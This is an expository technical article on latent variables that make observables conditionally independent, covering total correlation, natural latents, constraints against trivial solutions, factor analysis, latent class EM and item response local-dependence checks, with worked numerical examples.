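# Searching for Latent Factors That Minimize Residual Dependence Among Observables

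## What it means for a latent variable to explain dependence

A latent variable is a quantity that statisticians don't measure directly but add to a model to account for patterns among the quantities they do measure. Extraversion, for example, would account for why people who enjoy parties also tend to start conversations. The observables X1, ..., Xn are the measured quantities, X is all of them together, and Λ is the latent variable.

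Λ explains the dependence among the observables if they are statistically independent at every fixed value of Λ, so that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X2 from X1. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, illustrate this with two microphones that record one speaker. The recordings resemble each other because both contain the voice, and they differ because each microphone adds its own background noise. Given the voice, one recording provides no further information about the other. Statisticians, information theorists, signal-processing engineers and machine-learning researchers have worked on finding such a latent variable from the observables alone, with few explicit links between the fields.

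A test designer looks for latent factors to find out whether a questionnaire measures what it should. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) analyses about ten thousand people's ratings of fifty statements such as "I am the life of the party". The designers meant each statement to gauge one of five personality traits, but whether five hidden factors account for the answers is an empirical question. Engineers who compress data look for latent factors because if two sources have a part in common, they need to send that part only once.

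A third motive, newer and more philosophical, is to learn when one mind's concepts translate into another's. Two minds can make identical predictions about the observables while using quite different latents, and then nothing guarantees a translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when such a guarantee exists. The minds could be people from different cultures, a human and an AI system, or scientists on either side of a change of theory. Their theorems point to latents that explain the dependence and that an observer can also work out from each observable alone.

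### Measuring dependence in bits

All of this needs a measure of dependence, and the standard one starts from Claude Shannon's entropy. For a variable with finitely many values,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values x. It is the average uncertainty about X in bits, and it limits how far anyone can compress a record of X without loss. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.469 bits, since most guesses about it are right. The joint entropy H(X1, X2) applies the same formula to pairs of values, and the conditional entropy H(X1|X2) = H(X1, X2) − H(X2) is the average uncertainty about X1 that remains after an observer sees X2.

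Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning the other:

I(X1;X2) = H(X1) − H(X1|X2) = H(X1) + H(X2) − H(X1, X2).

Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X1;X2|Λ), is the mutual information between X1 and X2 computed within each value of Λ, then averaged using the probabilities of those values as weights.

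For more than two observables the natural extension is total correlation, which Ver Steeg (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation*, traces to Watanabe's work of 1960:

TC(X) = H(X1) + ... + H(Xn) − H(X).

With two observables, total correlation is their mutual information. In general, it is the number of extra bits needed to store the observables separately instead of jointly. Gallagher, Reing and colleagues (2016), in *Anchored Correlation Explanation*, point out that it does not measure correlation in the modern sense and suggest thinking of it as total dependence. For example, suppose two fair bits are independent and a third bit is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Every pair is independent, so all pairwise correlations are zero, but the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

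Total correlation can also be written as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the true joint distribution from the product of the observables' individual distributions. KL divergence measures, in bits, how far one probability distribution is from another. TC(X) is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the observables are mutually independent.

### Adding a latent and measuring what is left

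Formally, a latent is any conditional distribution P(Λ|X). For each combination of observed values, it gives the probabilities of picking each value of Λ. The choice may be deterministic, like a majority vote, or it may involve chance. Since the data already fix P(X), choosing P(Λ|X) fixes the whole joint distribution of X and Λ. This definition includes hidden causes, even though a cause comes before its effects, because a real cause also has a joint distribution with the observables and therefore a conditional distribution P(Λ|X).

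Residual dependence is the total correlation that remains, on average, given Λ:

TC(X|Λ) = Σ H(Xi|Λ) − H(X|Λ).

TC(X|Λ) measures how much information the observables still carry about one another once Λ is known. For two observables, it equals I(X1;X2|Λ). Wentworth and Lorell express the same quantity as the KL divergence between the true distribution of X and Λ and one in which the observables depend only on Λ. It is usually called mediation error in work on natural latents, and *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, an online essay, explicitly equates that error with TC(X|Λ).

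A short derivation turns the definition into something more useful. By the definition of mutual information, H(Xi|Λ) = H(Xi) − I(Xi;Λ) for each observable, and H(X|Λ) = H(X) − I(X;Λ) for all of them jointly. Substituting both gives

TC(X|Λ) = [Σ H(Xi) − H(X)] − Σ I(Xi;Λ) + I(X;Λ),

and the bracket is TC(X). Hence

TC(X|Λ) = TC(X) − Σ I(Xi;Λ) + I(X;Λ).

The first term depends only on the data. The second subtracts the information Λ carries about each observable separately, so a fact that shows up in five observables is subtracted five times. The last term adds the information Λ carries about the observables as a whole, which counts that fact once. Only information that several observables share therefore lowers the residual dependence.

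In a toy case from Karakasis and Saad, A, B and C are independent fair bits, X1 = (A, B) and X2 = (A, C). The observables share the bit A, so TC(X) = 1.

- With Λ = A, the rewards come to 2 and the charge to 1. Residual dependence falls from 1 to 0.
- With Λ = B, a bit private to X1, reward and charge are both 1, and residual dependence stays at 1.
- With Λ = (A, B), the rewards are 3 and the charge is 2, so residual dependence is again 0. The private bit rides along for free.
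- If Λ records only whether B and C differ, neither observable alone is informative about it, so the reward is 0 and the charge 1. Residual dependence *rises* to 2 bits.

Conditioning on a badly chosen latent can create dependence. In the last case, someone who knows X1 can at first work out only the A part of X2, but can compute all of X2 after learning whether B and C differ.

The third case shows that residual dependence cannot distinguish the shared bit A from the whole of X1, although most people would say that the observables have only A in common. Two other quantities can distinguish A from X1.

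The deterministic redundancy error for observable i is H(Λ|Xi), the average number of bits that someone who sees only Xi would still need to determine Λ. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains this intuition. Wentworth and Lorell want the error to be small for every i. Their example is a photograph of a bicycle cut into small patches, where the bicycle's colour has low error to the extent that any one patch reveals it. In the toy case, Λ = A has zero error given either observable, while Λ = (A, B) has an error of 1 bit given X2, which contains no information about B.

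The stochastic redundancy error is I(Λ; other observables | Xi). Intuitively, it is how much the rest of the observables would add about Λ for someone who has already seen Xi. This is the more lenient requirement, because it ignores any randomness in Λ that has nothing to do with the data. Append an unrelated coin flip to A and the stochastic error stays at zero, while the deterministic error goes up to 1 bit. In general

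H(Λ|Xi) = I(Λ; other observables | Xi) + H(Λ|X),

so the two errors differ by whatever uncertainty about Λ remains even after seeing every observable. Continuous latents need some care here. As Karakasis and Saad note, the entropy of a continuous variable is infinite, so the deterministic error makes sense only after someone rounds Λ to a finite precision. The stochastic error, being a mutual information, does not need the rounding.

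### Three noisy sensors

Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight, with outcome Λ, and three sensors each report how it landed. Each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent given Λ.

The sensors all report heads either because the coin landed heads and all three are right, or because it landed tails and all three are wrong. The probability is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365, and it is the same for three reports of tails. Each of the six split patterns has probability 0.5 × (0.9² × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.1² × 0.9) = 0.045. The joint entropy is therefore

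H(X) = −2 × 0.365 log₂ 0.365 − 6 × 0.045 log₂ 0.045 ≈ 1.061 + 1.208 = 2.269 bits.

Each sensor reports heads half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Therefore TC(X) ≈ 3 − 2.269 = 0.731 bits, which is the dependence that a latent has to explain.

Now condition on the coin. Each report becomes a 90/10 variable with an entropy of 0.469 bits, and the independent errors simply add up, so H(X|Λ) ≈ 3 × 0.469 = 1.407. The sensors together give I(X;Λ) ≈ 2.269 − 1.407 = 0.862 bits about the coin. One sensor gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and three times that is Σ I(Xi;Λ) ≈ 1.593. The identity then reads

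TC(X|Λ) ≈ 0.731 − 1.593 + 0.862 = 0,

as it should, since the set-up made the reports independent given the coin.

The coin satisfies redundancy less well. Its deterministic error is H(Λ|Xi) ≈ 0.469 bits, because each report has a 10% chance of being wrong. Its stochastic error is 0.862 − 0.531 ≈ 0.331 bits, which is the information about the coin that the other two reports would add. The two errors differ by 0.138 bits, the uncertainty about the coin that remains after all three reports. So a latent can explain all the dependence among the observables without being easy to infer from any one of them.

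For comparison, let Λ be the majority vote of the sensors. The vote is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is fully determined by the reports, so I(X;Λ) = 1. Each sensor agrees with the majority 91% of the time, so I(Xi;Λ) ≈ 0.564, and the sum over sensors is about 1.691. Residual dependence is therefore 0.731 − 1.691 + 1 ≈ 0.040 bits. The vote leaves a little dependence unexplained, but its deterministic redundancy error, about 0.436 bits, is slightly lower than the coin's. Which latent is better depends on whether low residual dependence or low redundancy error matters more.

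### Explanation without causation

A latent with zero residual dependence need not have produced the observables, although the coin did produce the reports. As Ver Steeg notes, "explanation" here has only a statistical meaning. Wentworth and Lorell observe that for any two observables X1 and X2, X1 itself is a latent that makes them independent, because once X1 is known, X2 provides no further information about it. Yet one sensor's report does not cause another's. A full copy of the data also leaves zero residual dependence, so every method needs some constraint to exclude such answers.

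The sensor example has a subtler counterexample. Suppose someone who never sees the coin reads the three reports and writes down a random guess. If the reports are unanimous, the guess is the reported side with probability 0.9986, and if they are split, it is the majority side with probability 0.9. These are the probabilities P(Λ|X) for the real coin, so the guess has the same joint distribution with the reports as the coin does. Every number above is therefore the same, including the zero, even though the guess was made after the sensors reported and cannot have influenced them.

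If a factor constructed from the data leaves zero residual dependence, it can also serve as the starting point of a model that draws Λ first and then each observable separately given Λ. Ver Steeg calls this flipping the arrows. With several factors, the factors must also be independent of one another. The original and flipped models both fit P(X) perfectly, and no calculation on the joint distribution favours one over the other. Turning the coin over by hand and checking whether the reports change would show which model has the causal direction right.

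These calculations also assume that P(X) is known, but in practice people have only a finite sample. Karakasis and Saad warn that when a method transforms each observable and looks for agreement, a rich enough class of transformations can make two views agree on the sample even if they share nothing concrete. A shared factor that an algorithm finds may therefore not be a real regularity, let alone a cause.

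## Trivial solutions and the constraints that rule them out

Minimizing TC(X|Λ) without other constraints is trivial. Setting Λ to a full copy of the observables always gives zero, but this only duplicates the data. When there are only two observables, a copy of either one also gives zero.

Karakasis and Saad show that with more than two observables, Λ can remove all residual dependence by copying all but one of them. The copied observables are fixed given Λ, so they cannot vary with each other or with the remaining one. For the three sensors, copying one report leaves 0.091 bits of residual dependence, and copying two leaves none.

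### A latent that always exists

Suppes and Zanotti (1981) turned this into a theorem about common causes in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* If fever and headaches tend to occur together, doctors look for a disease that causes both. Suppes and Zanotti's criterion for such a cause is that the symptoms become independent given it. They proved that for observables with two values each, a latent that meets this criterion exists if and only if the observables have a joint probability distribution.

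If Λ exists, averaging over its values gives a joint distribution of the observables. Conversely, given a joint distribution, n two-valued observables have 2ⁿ possible joint outcomes. We can number these outcomes and define Λ as the number of the one that occurs, which makes Λ a full copy of the observables. Given Λ, every observable takes its value with probability 1, so the joint probability is a product of ones and the observables are conditionally independent. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* (Suppes, de Barros and Oas, 1998) states the theorem for any finite or continuous observables.

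Any dataset that records all the observables together meets the requirement for a joint distribution. The requirement can fail only when separate experiments supply statistics on different pairs of observables and no joint distribution matches them all. For example, three yes/no variables cannot each be the opposite of the other two. Quantum experiments produce such failures, which is why Suppes and Zanotti relate their theorem to John Bell's work on hidden variables. For ordinary data an exact latent always exists, so its existence is no evidence of a common cause. Suppes and Zanotti say that the "artificial character" of their latent severely limits its scientific interest.

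### Four latents for the three sensors

A constant latent fails in the opposite way. If Λ always equals 7, we know its value without seeing any observable, so its redundancy errors are zero. But conditioning on it removes none of TC(X). The table compares it with three other latents for the sensors, in bits.

| Latent Λ | Entropy H(Λ) | Rate I(X;Λ) | Residual dependence TC(X\|Λ) | Redundancy error H(Λ\|Xi) |
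|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.731 | 0 |
| Full copy | 2.269 | 2.269 | 0 | 1.269 |
| True coin | 1 | 0.862 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.436 |

The full copy is worse than the coin because it has the same residual dependence and a much larger redundancy error. The other three candidates trade one error against the other. To lower the residual dependence, Λ has to carry information that the reports share, and no single noisy report reveals that information exactly. The best choice also depends on how the errors are weighted. If residual dependence counts once and the redundancy error counts once for each sensor, the constant has the lowest total at 0.731 bits, compared with 1.348 for the vote and 1.407 for the coin. Minimizing this sum would therefore select the constant over the coin, even though the coin is the true cause.

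*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* uses the entropy of Λ to control the tradeoff between the two errors, and argues that at a fixed entropy, the latent with the largest Σ I(Xi;Λ) minimizes both. The proof relies on I(X;Λ) = H(Λ), which holds for any latent computed from the data, such as the vote, but not for the coin. Without this condition, the claim can fail. The coin and the vote both have an entropy of 1 bit, and the vote has the larger sum, 1.691 against 1.593, but it leaves more residual dependence.

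### Limiting the size of the latent

The simplest capacity constraint allows Λ only k values. If X1 and X2 are independent at each value of Λ, their joint probability table at that value is a column times a row, which has rank one. The full table is a weighted sum of k such tables, so its rank is at most k. *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery* (Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2018) uses this bound, setting k below the number of values of either observable, which excludes copies. It then considers random distributions in which X1 affects X2 directly, in addition to any hidden cause. With probability 1, no latent with k values makes X1 and X2 exactly independent given the latent. Finding a small exact latent is therefore informative, unlike finding Suppes and Zanotti's latent.

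The limit has to be tight, though. Ver Steeg and Galstyan, who also fix k in their search, note that residual dependence reaches zero at some finite k. For the three sensors, k = 2 is tight enough, because a uniqueness theorem by Kruskal, which Karakasis and Saad cite, implies that the coin is the only exact latent with two values, apart from swapping its labels. At k = 4, a copy of two reports is also an exact latent. Limiting k doesn't help with a pair of yes/no variables, such as the reports of only two sensors, because a copy of one report already fits within k = 2, and k = 1 allows only a constant.

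A limit on the entropy H(Λ) takes each value's probability into account, so a value that Λ takes once in a thousand cases adds little entropy. Kocaoglu and colleagues conjecture that most directly dependent pairs need a latent with nearly as much entropy as the less uncertain observable, which would make the latent about as complex as a copy of that observable. In simulations with 20 values per observable, they distinguished purely hidden causes from direct effects almost perfectly when the true latent had less than about 3 bits of entropy.

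But sometimes a copy of one observable is the exact latent with the lowest entropy. In *Exact Common Information*, Kumar, Li and El Gamal (2014) analyse a fair bit X1 and a second observable X2 that is blank with probability p and otherwise equals X1. The least entropy of any exact latent is the smaller of 1 and h(p) + 1 − p, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. These are the entropies of X1 and X2, so for every p, copying the observable with the lower entropy is optimal.

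A limit on the rate I(X;Λ) charges Λ only for what it says about the data. The two costs differ by the noise in Λ:

H(Λ) = I(X;Λ) + H(Λ|X).

Appending fifty unrelated fair coin flips to Λ raises its entropy by 50 bits without changing the rate. A low-rate latent can therefore be very noisy, whereas a limit on entropy also restricts noise, since every bit of noise counts toward that limit.

In Kumar and colleagues' example with p = 0.8, the exact latent with the lowest entropy is a copy of X2, at 0.922 bits. A different exact latent has the lowest rate, 0.722 bits. It equals X1 40% of the time and is blank otherwise, and X2 repeats half of its non-blank values. Its entropy is 1.371 bits, of which 0.649 bits are noise that cannot be predicted even from both observables. An entropy limit of 1 bit would exclude this latent but allow the copy of X2, which carries more information about the data.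 A rate limit does not always exclude copies either, because for p up to one half the lowest rate is 1 bit, and a copy of X1 attains it.

### Putting a price on the rate

Instead of a hard limit, one can charge for the rate and minimize

TC(X|Λ) + β I(X;Λ).

Here β is the number of bits of residual dependence that one would accept to save one bit of rate. At β = 0 the full copy is optimal again. When β is large enough, the constant is optimal because its rate is zero.

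The best achievable pairs of residual dependence and rate form a frontier between these extremes. For two observables, *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (Sula and Gastpar, 2019) studies the least rate at which the residual dependence is at most γ, and proves that this rate is convex in γ. At γ = 0 it equals Wyner's common information. *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) adds that the rate is zero exactly when γ is at least I(X1;X2), the residual dependence that a constant latent factor leaves.

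The identity for residual dependence gives a bound on the price at which the constant takes over. Substituting it turns the objective into

TC(X) − Σ I(Xi;Λ) + (1 + β) I(X;Λ).

No single observable Xᵢ is more informative about Λ than all n together, so the sum of the I(Xᵢ;Λ) is at most n times I(X;Λ). Therefore, no Λ does better than a constant when β ≥ n − 1, which for two observables means β ≥ 1.

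The constant can become optimal at a much smaller β. Sula and Gastpar derive an exact formula for two Gaussian observables with correlation ρ. Minimizing the penalized objective with their formula shows that, for positive ρ, the constant is optimal whenever β ≥ ρ. For smaller β, the optimal latent leaves a residual dependence of ½ log₂[1/(1 − β²)], which is above zero for every positive β, so a penalized search on such data never returns an exact latent. With ρ = 0.5, removing all 0.208 bits of dependence takes a rate of 0.792 bits. At β = 0.25, the optimal latent has a rate of only 0.424 bits and leaves 0.047 bits of dependence.

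For the three sensors, the objective is 0.862β with the coin as the latent factor and 0.731 with the constant, so they tie at β ≈ 0.85. Lower values are better. At β = 1 the constant beats the coin, but a noisy report of the coin beats both. A report that gives the wrong side 30% of the time has a rate of 0.106 bits and leaves 0.612 bits of dependence, for a total of 0.718. At moderate β, a degraded version of the true factor can therefore score better than the factor itself.

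### Limiting the form of the latent

A model family constrains how each observable may depend on Λ without limiting the size of Λ. Suppes and colleagues give an example with two observables that take the values 1 and −1, where the two ways of disagreeing are equally likely. They require both observables to have the same average at every value of Λ. This excludes the full copy if the observables ever disagree, because at such an outcome one average is 1 and the other is −1. It also excludes every pair with a negative correlation. Within each value of Λ, independence makes the average of X1X2 the square of their shared average, so averaging over Λ gives a correlation of zero or more. Because a model family can rule out a dataset altogether, it is a testable assumption.

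Restricting the latent to a family of distributions can still allow it to be a copy of an observable. Suppes and Zanotti contrast their artificial latent with a Gaussian one, which makes two Gaussian observables conditionally independent without determining either. If Λ has correlation a with X1 and b with X2, conditional independence requires only that ab = ρ, where ρ is the correlation between X1 and X2. For a positive ρ, they choose a = b = √ρ. But a = 1 and b = ρ also satisfies the equation, and then Λ is X1 up to a change of scale. With only two observables, restricting the latent to the Gaussian family therefore doesn't determine which latent to report.

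A tree structure gives each observable a single parent. Ver Steeg and Galstyan divide the observables into separate groups with one latent each, so one latent cannot combine several unrelated groups. Splitting the observables into too many groups doesn't help, because an observable alone in its group has no dependence to explain. But a latent that copies all the observables in its group would still explain all the dependence among them, so they also limit the number of values each latent can take.

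Requiring a tree also excludes some reasonable explanations. Karakasis and Saad describe a case that reduces to three independent fair bits U, V and T, with X1 = (U, V), X2 = (V, T) and X3 = (T, U). Each pair of observables shares one bit. The obvious explanation uses one latent for each bit, but this gives every observable two parents, which a tree does not allow. A single parent for all three observables must carry all three bits to leave no residual dependence, which makes it a full copy of the data.

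The last constraint, recoverability, requires that an observer can work out Λ from each observable alone. Karakasis and Saad imagine software on two traffic cameras that labels the same objects with different vocabularies. If one system says "car" where the other says "sedan" or "SUV", both can translate their label into "light vehicle", but only the second can tell a sedan from an SUV. Recoverability therefore removes private detail and noise, but not the constant, since both systems could translate every label into "object". To avoid the constant, Gács and Körner choose the shared label with the most entropy. For the sensors, even this returns the constant, because any two reports can disagree, and exact recovery from noisy reports is impossible.

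Requiring both low residual dependence and low redundancy error penalizes the two kinds of trivial latent, a constant and a copy of one observable. Alfred and Jeremy's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* compares them for two observables. The constant's only error is I(X1;X2), which is small when the observables are nearly independent. A copy of X1 has only the error H(X1|X2), so it does well when X2 nearly determines X1. Neither does well in an example from a commenter on the essay, in which two strings of 2k random bits agree on their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The constant and the copies each have an error of k bits, while the shared half has none.

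### How the constraint selects the answer

Take only two of the sensors. Each of the following latents leaves exactly zero residual dependence, and each has two values.

| Latent Λ | Entropy H(Λ) | Rate I(X;Λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of one report | 1 | 1 |
| True coin | 1 | 0.742 |
| Lopsided latent | 0.965 | 0.851 |

The lopsided latent comes from Kumar and colleagues' solution for pairs of two-valued observables. With probability 0.39, it takes a value that makes both sensors certain to report heads. Otherwise, each sensor independently reports heads 18% of the time. This latent doesn't correspond to anything in the set-up, but it and its mirror image for tails have the lowest entropy of any exact latent. Minimizing the rate selects the coin instead, while limiting the latent to two values permits the coin and both lopsided latents. The independence condition doesn't distinguish between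 these candidates, because they all satisfy it exactly.

The same sensitivity appears in real data. Kocaoglu and colleagues studied eight attributes, such as education and occupation, in 45,222 records from the Adult census dataset. For each pair, they searched for the lowest-entropy latent that brought the residual dependence below 0.0005. If its entropy was under a threshold, they concluded that the two attributes had no direct link. With the threshold at 80% of the less uncertain attribute's entropy, their network differed by one link from the one that a standard hill-climbing method found. With the threshold at 100%, every link disappeared, because a latent then counted as an explanation even if its entropy was only slightly below that of a copy of the less uncertain attribute.

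## Factor analysis, latent class and item response models

Psychometricians, the statisticians who study tests and questionnaires, approach the problem from the other end. They write down a model in which the residual dependence is exactly zero, fit it to people's answers, and check whether the answers contradict it. Their name for this condition is local independence:

P(x1, ..., xn | Λ) = P(x1|Λ) × ... × P(xn|Λ).

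Factor analysis, latent class analysis and item response models all assume that the observables are independent given the latent variables. In factor analysis, both the latents and the observables, such as test scores, are continuous. Latent class analysis sorts people into a few types. Item response models place people on a continuous scale of ability, using single answers that are each right or wrong as the observables.

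### Factor analysis

In factor analysis, each observable is a weighted sum of k latent factors plus noise of its own. The weights are called loadings. If the factors have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other and with the noise, the covariance matrix of the observables is

Cov(X) = LLᵀ + Ψ.

L is the table of loadings, with a row for each observable and a column for each factor. Ψ has the noise variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Those zeros express the local independence assumption, because only the noise varies once the factors Λ are fixed. For Gaussian variables, zero correlation means full independence.

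Suppose pupils take tests in vocabulary, grammar and reading that load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor. If each test is scaled to variance 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Vocabulary therefore correlates 0.56 with grammar and 0.48 with reading, and grammar correlates 0.42 with reading.

An analyst can recover all three loadings from these correlations alone. Multiplying vocabulary's two correlations and dividing by the remaining one gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, the square of its loading, 0.8. The same calculation gives squared loadings of 0.49 for grammar and 0.36 for reading.

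The total correlation of Gaussian variables is −½ log₂ det R, where R is their correlation matrix. Here det R ≈ 0.505, so the total correlation of the tests is about 0.49 bits. Given Λ, the tests' covariance matrix Ψ is diagonal, so their total correlation is 0. The identity for residual dependence gives the same result. The tests' individual mutual informations with Λ sum to 1.54 bits, their joint mutual information with Λ is 1.05 bits, and 0.49 − 1.54 + 1.05 = 0.

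Three tests provide only a weak check on the one-factor model, because three loadings can reproduce most sets of three correlations. An exception is correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, which would require one test to have a squared loading of 1.28, more than its total variance of 1.

A fourth test provides a real check. Suppose a history test has a loading of 0.5 but uses the same passage as the reading test, so the two correlate 0.45 instead of 0.30. Calculated from vocabulary, grammar and reading, the vocabulary loading is 0.8. Calculated from vocabulary, reading and history, it is √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.45) ≈ 0.65. One factor cannot account for both results. (Algorithms that learn latent trees exploit such conditions, known as tetrad constraints.)

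### Latent classes and expectation–maximization

A latent class model makes Λ one of k classes. If class c contains a share π_c of the population, then

P(x) = Σ π_c × P(x1|c) × ... × P(xn|c),

where the sum runs over the classes. Statisticians call this a mixture of product distributions. The three noisy sensors, each right 90% of the time, fit the description with heads and tails as the two classes.

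To estimate such a model from the reports alone, an analyst faces a circular problem. Anyone who knew how each coin landed could count how often each sensor was right, and anyone who knew the sensors' accuracy could work out how each coin probably landed. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between the two calculations:

1. Start with a guess, say that the coin is fair and every sensor is right 70% of the time.
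2. In the expectation step, use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each class for every pattern of reports. For three reports of heads, the probability of heads is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.927. For two heads and one tails, it is 0.7.
3. In the maximization step, treat these probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimate the model. Three reports of heads make up 36.5% of tosses, and 0.927 of that share counts towards the heads class. Adding the split patterns, the first sensor reports heads in 0.415 of all tosses that count as heads. The heads class has a total weight of 0.5, so the sensor's new estimated accuracy is 0.830.
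4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The residual dependence in the table is for a Λ drawn with the probabilities from the expectation step.

| Round | Estimated accuracy | TC(X\|Λ) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.830 | 0.192 |
| 2 | 0.888 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.899 | 0.0004 |

TC(X|Λ) can never rise from one round of expectation-maximization to the next. Both steps minimize the KL divergence of the joint distribution of reports and classes from the latent class model. The expectation step minimizes it over the class probabilities with the model fixed. The maximization step minimizes it over the model with the class probabilities fixed, and the minimum it reaches is exactly TC(X|Λ). Fitting k classes by maximum likelihood is therefore the same problem as finding the Λ with k values that leaves the least residual dependence. The residual dependence at the best solution equals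 the KL divergence of the observed frequencies from the fitted model.

EM does not always find the best solution. If the initial accuracy is 50%, the expectation step gives every pattern a probability of 0.5 and the maximization step returns 50% again, so the estimate never changes. The latent variable then carries no information about the observables. An initial accuracy of 30% leads to 10%, which is the correct model with the class labels swapped. To avoid poor solutions, analysts usually run EM from several starting points and keep the best fit.

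### Item response models

The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability of a right answer to item i as

P(Xi = 1|Λ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(Λ − bᵢ))).

The difficulty bᵢ is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering item i correctly. The discrimination aᵢ determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. With a = 1 and b = 0, someone of ability 0 answers correctly half the time and someone of ability 1 does so 73% of the time. The Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination, and a three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success to account for guessing.

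Noventa, Spoto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Modeling of Local Dependence*, note that the two-parameter model is equivalent to factor analysis of yes/no variables, so discriminations correspond to loadings. They also calculate that if two items both have a = 1 and b = 0 and ability is normally distributed, people answer both correctly 29.3% of the time, against 25% if the answers were independent. The mutual information between the answers is only 0.021 bits, which is one reason that tests need many items.

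Software commonly fits these models with EM too. The expectation step produces a distribution over abilities for each person instead of a probability for each class.

### When the latent is unique

A perfect fit may still leave the latent undetermined. With two or more factors, anyone can rotate them without changing the fit, because for any rotation matrix Q,

(LQ)(LQ)ᵀ = LQQᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ.

Suppose verbal tests load 0.8 on one factor and 0 on another, while mathematics tests do the reverse. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives the verbal tests loadings of 0.57 and 0.57, and the mathematics tests 0.57 and −0.57. The factors then represent a general ability and a leaning towards words over numbers, instead of two unrelated abilities. Both versions imply a correlation of 0.64 between tests of the same subject and 0 between tests of different subjects, and both leave zero residual dependence.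 Analysts often prefer the rotation with the most loadings near zero because it is easier to interpret, but the covariances don't support one rotation over another. With a single factor, only its sign is arbitrary.

Latent classes don't have this freedom if there are enough observables. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, build on Kruskal's uniqueness theorem, which covers three observables. For each observable, write its distribution in each of the r classes as a row of a matrix. The matrix has Kruskal rank I if every set of I rows is linearly independent and I is the largest number for which this holds. If the three ranks satisfy

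I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

and no class is empty, then P(X) determines the whole model up to the labels of the classes. Each sensor has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are independent, so its rank is 2. The sum is 6, exactly the 2 × 2 + 2 that the theorem requires. With only two observables and two or more classes, the decomposition is not unique, as in the case of two sensors.

Allman and colleagues extend the theorem to longer questionnaires by dividing the items into three groups and treating each group as one observable with many values. For example, five yes/no items can form two pairs and a single item, with 4, 4 and 2 possible values. With four classes, the ranks are typically 4, 4 and 2, which sum to the required 10. In general, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes/no items are enough for r classes, where the brackets mean rounding up.

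This result is generic, meaning that it can fail only on a set of parameter values with zero volume. If two classes have the same response probabilities on every item, for instance, the data can determine only their combined share. Having more free probabilities than parameters does not guarantee that the parameters can be recovered. Allman and colleagues cite Leo Goodman's example of three classes and four yes/no items, which has 14 parameters and 15 free probabilities. The distributions this model can produce have only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings fit equally well.

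The theorem also assumes that the number of classes and the exact P(X) are known. With a finite sample, classes that are nearly alike can be almost as hard to separate as identical ones.

### Finding leftover dependence

The usual check in factor analysis is to subtract the correlations implied by the fitted loadings from the observed correlations. With the true loadings, the residual for reading and history would be 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

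Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic applies the same idea to item responses. For each person and item, the residual is the answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the probability of a right answer at that person's estimated ability. Q3 is the correlation of two items' residuals across people. The Chen–Thissen indices, X² and G², compare the four observed counts for a pair of items (both right, both wrong, and the two mixed outcomes) with the counts the model predicts. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, report that these indices are no more powerful than Q3 but closely follow a known chi-squared distribution when the model is right, so analysts can compute p-values for them.

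All three statistics examine pairs, so they would miss a dependence like that of the third bit that records whether two others differ.

Q3 also estimates ability from the same answers it uses to compute the residuals. In the Rasch model, this estimate makes each person's expected total score match the actual one, at least approximately, so their residuals add up to about zero. If n residuals of equal variance add up to exactly zero, their average correlation is −1/(n − 1), even when local independence holds. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, a 2026 paper on grading criteria for AI outputs, avoids part of this problem by leaving both criteria being tested out of the score it conditions on.

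Researchers have also used cutoffs for Q3 ranging from 0.1 to 0.7. Christensen and colleagues simulated 204 combinations of test length, sample size, number of response categories and average ability. For each, they generated 10,000 datasets with no local dependence and recorded the largest Q3. It grew with the number of items and shrank with the number of people, so no fixed cutoff suits every test. The largest Q3 varied less when measured relative to the average Q3. A pair of items with a Q3 more than 0.2 above the average probably violates local independence, and independent items seldom exceed the average by 0.3. For a more exact cutoff, they recommend simulating data from the fitted model.

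They applied this to teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine signs of hyperactivity. The average Q3 was −0.12, close to the −1/8 that the formula gives. Q3 was 0.34 for "Blurts out answers" and "Difficulty awaiting turn", and 0.26 for "Leaves seat" and "Runs about or climbs excessively". In simulations without dependence, the largest value exceeded 0.24 only 1% of the time. A cutoff of 0.3 would have missed the second pair, even though running about a classroom almost always involves leaving the seat.

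Residual dependence can reveal how the designers organised a questionnaire. *Translation, cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the age-friendly cities and communities questionnaire for Sweden* examines 253 pairs of items and flags 22 for residual dependence. In 21 of these pairs, both items cover the same topic, such as transport or housing. The analysts therefore merged the 23 items into nine groups, one for each topic.

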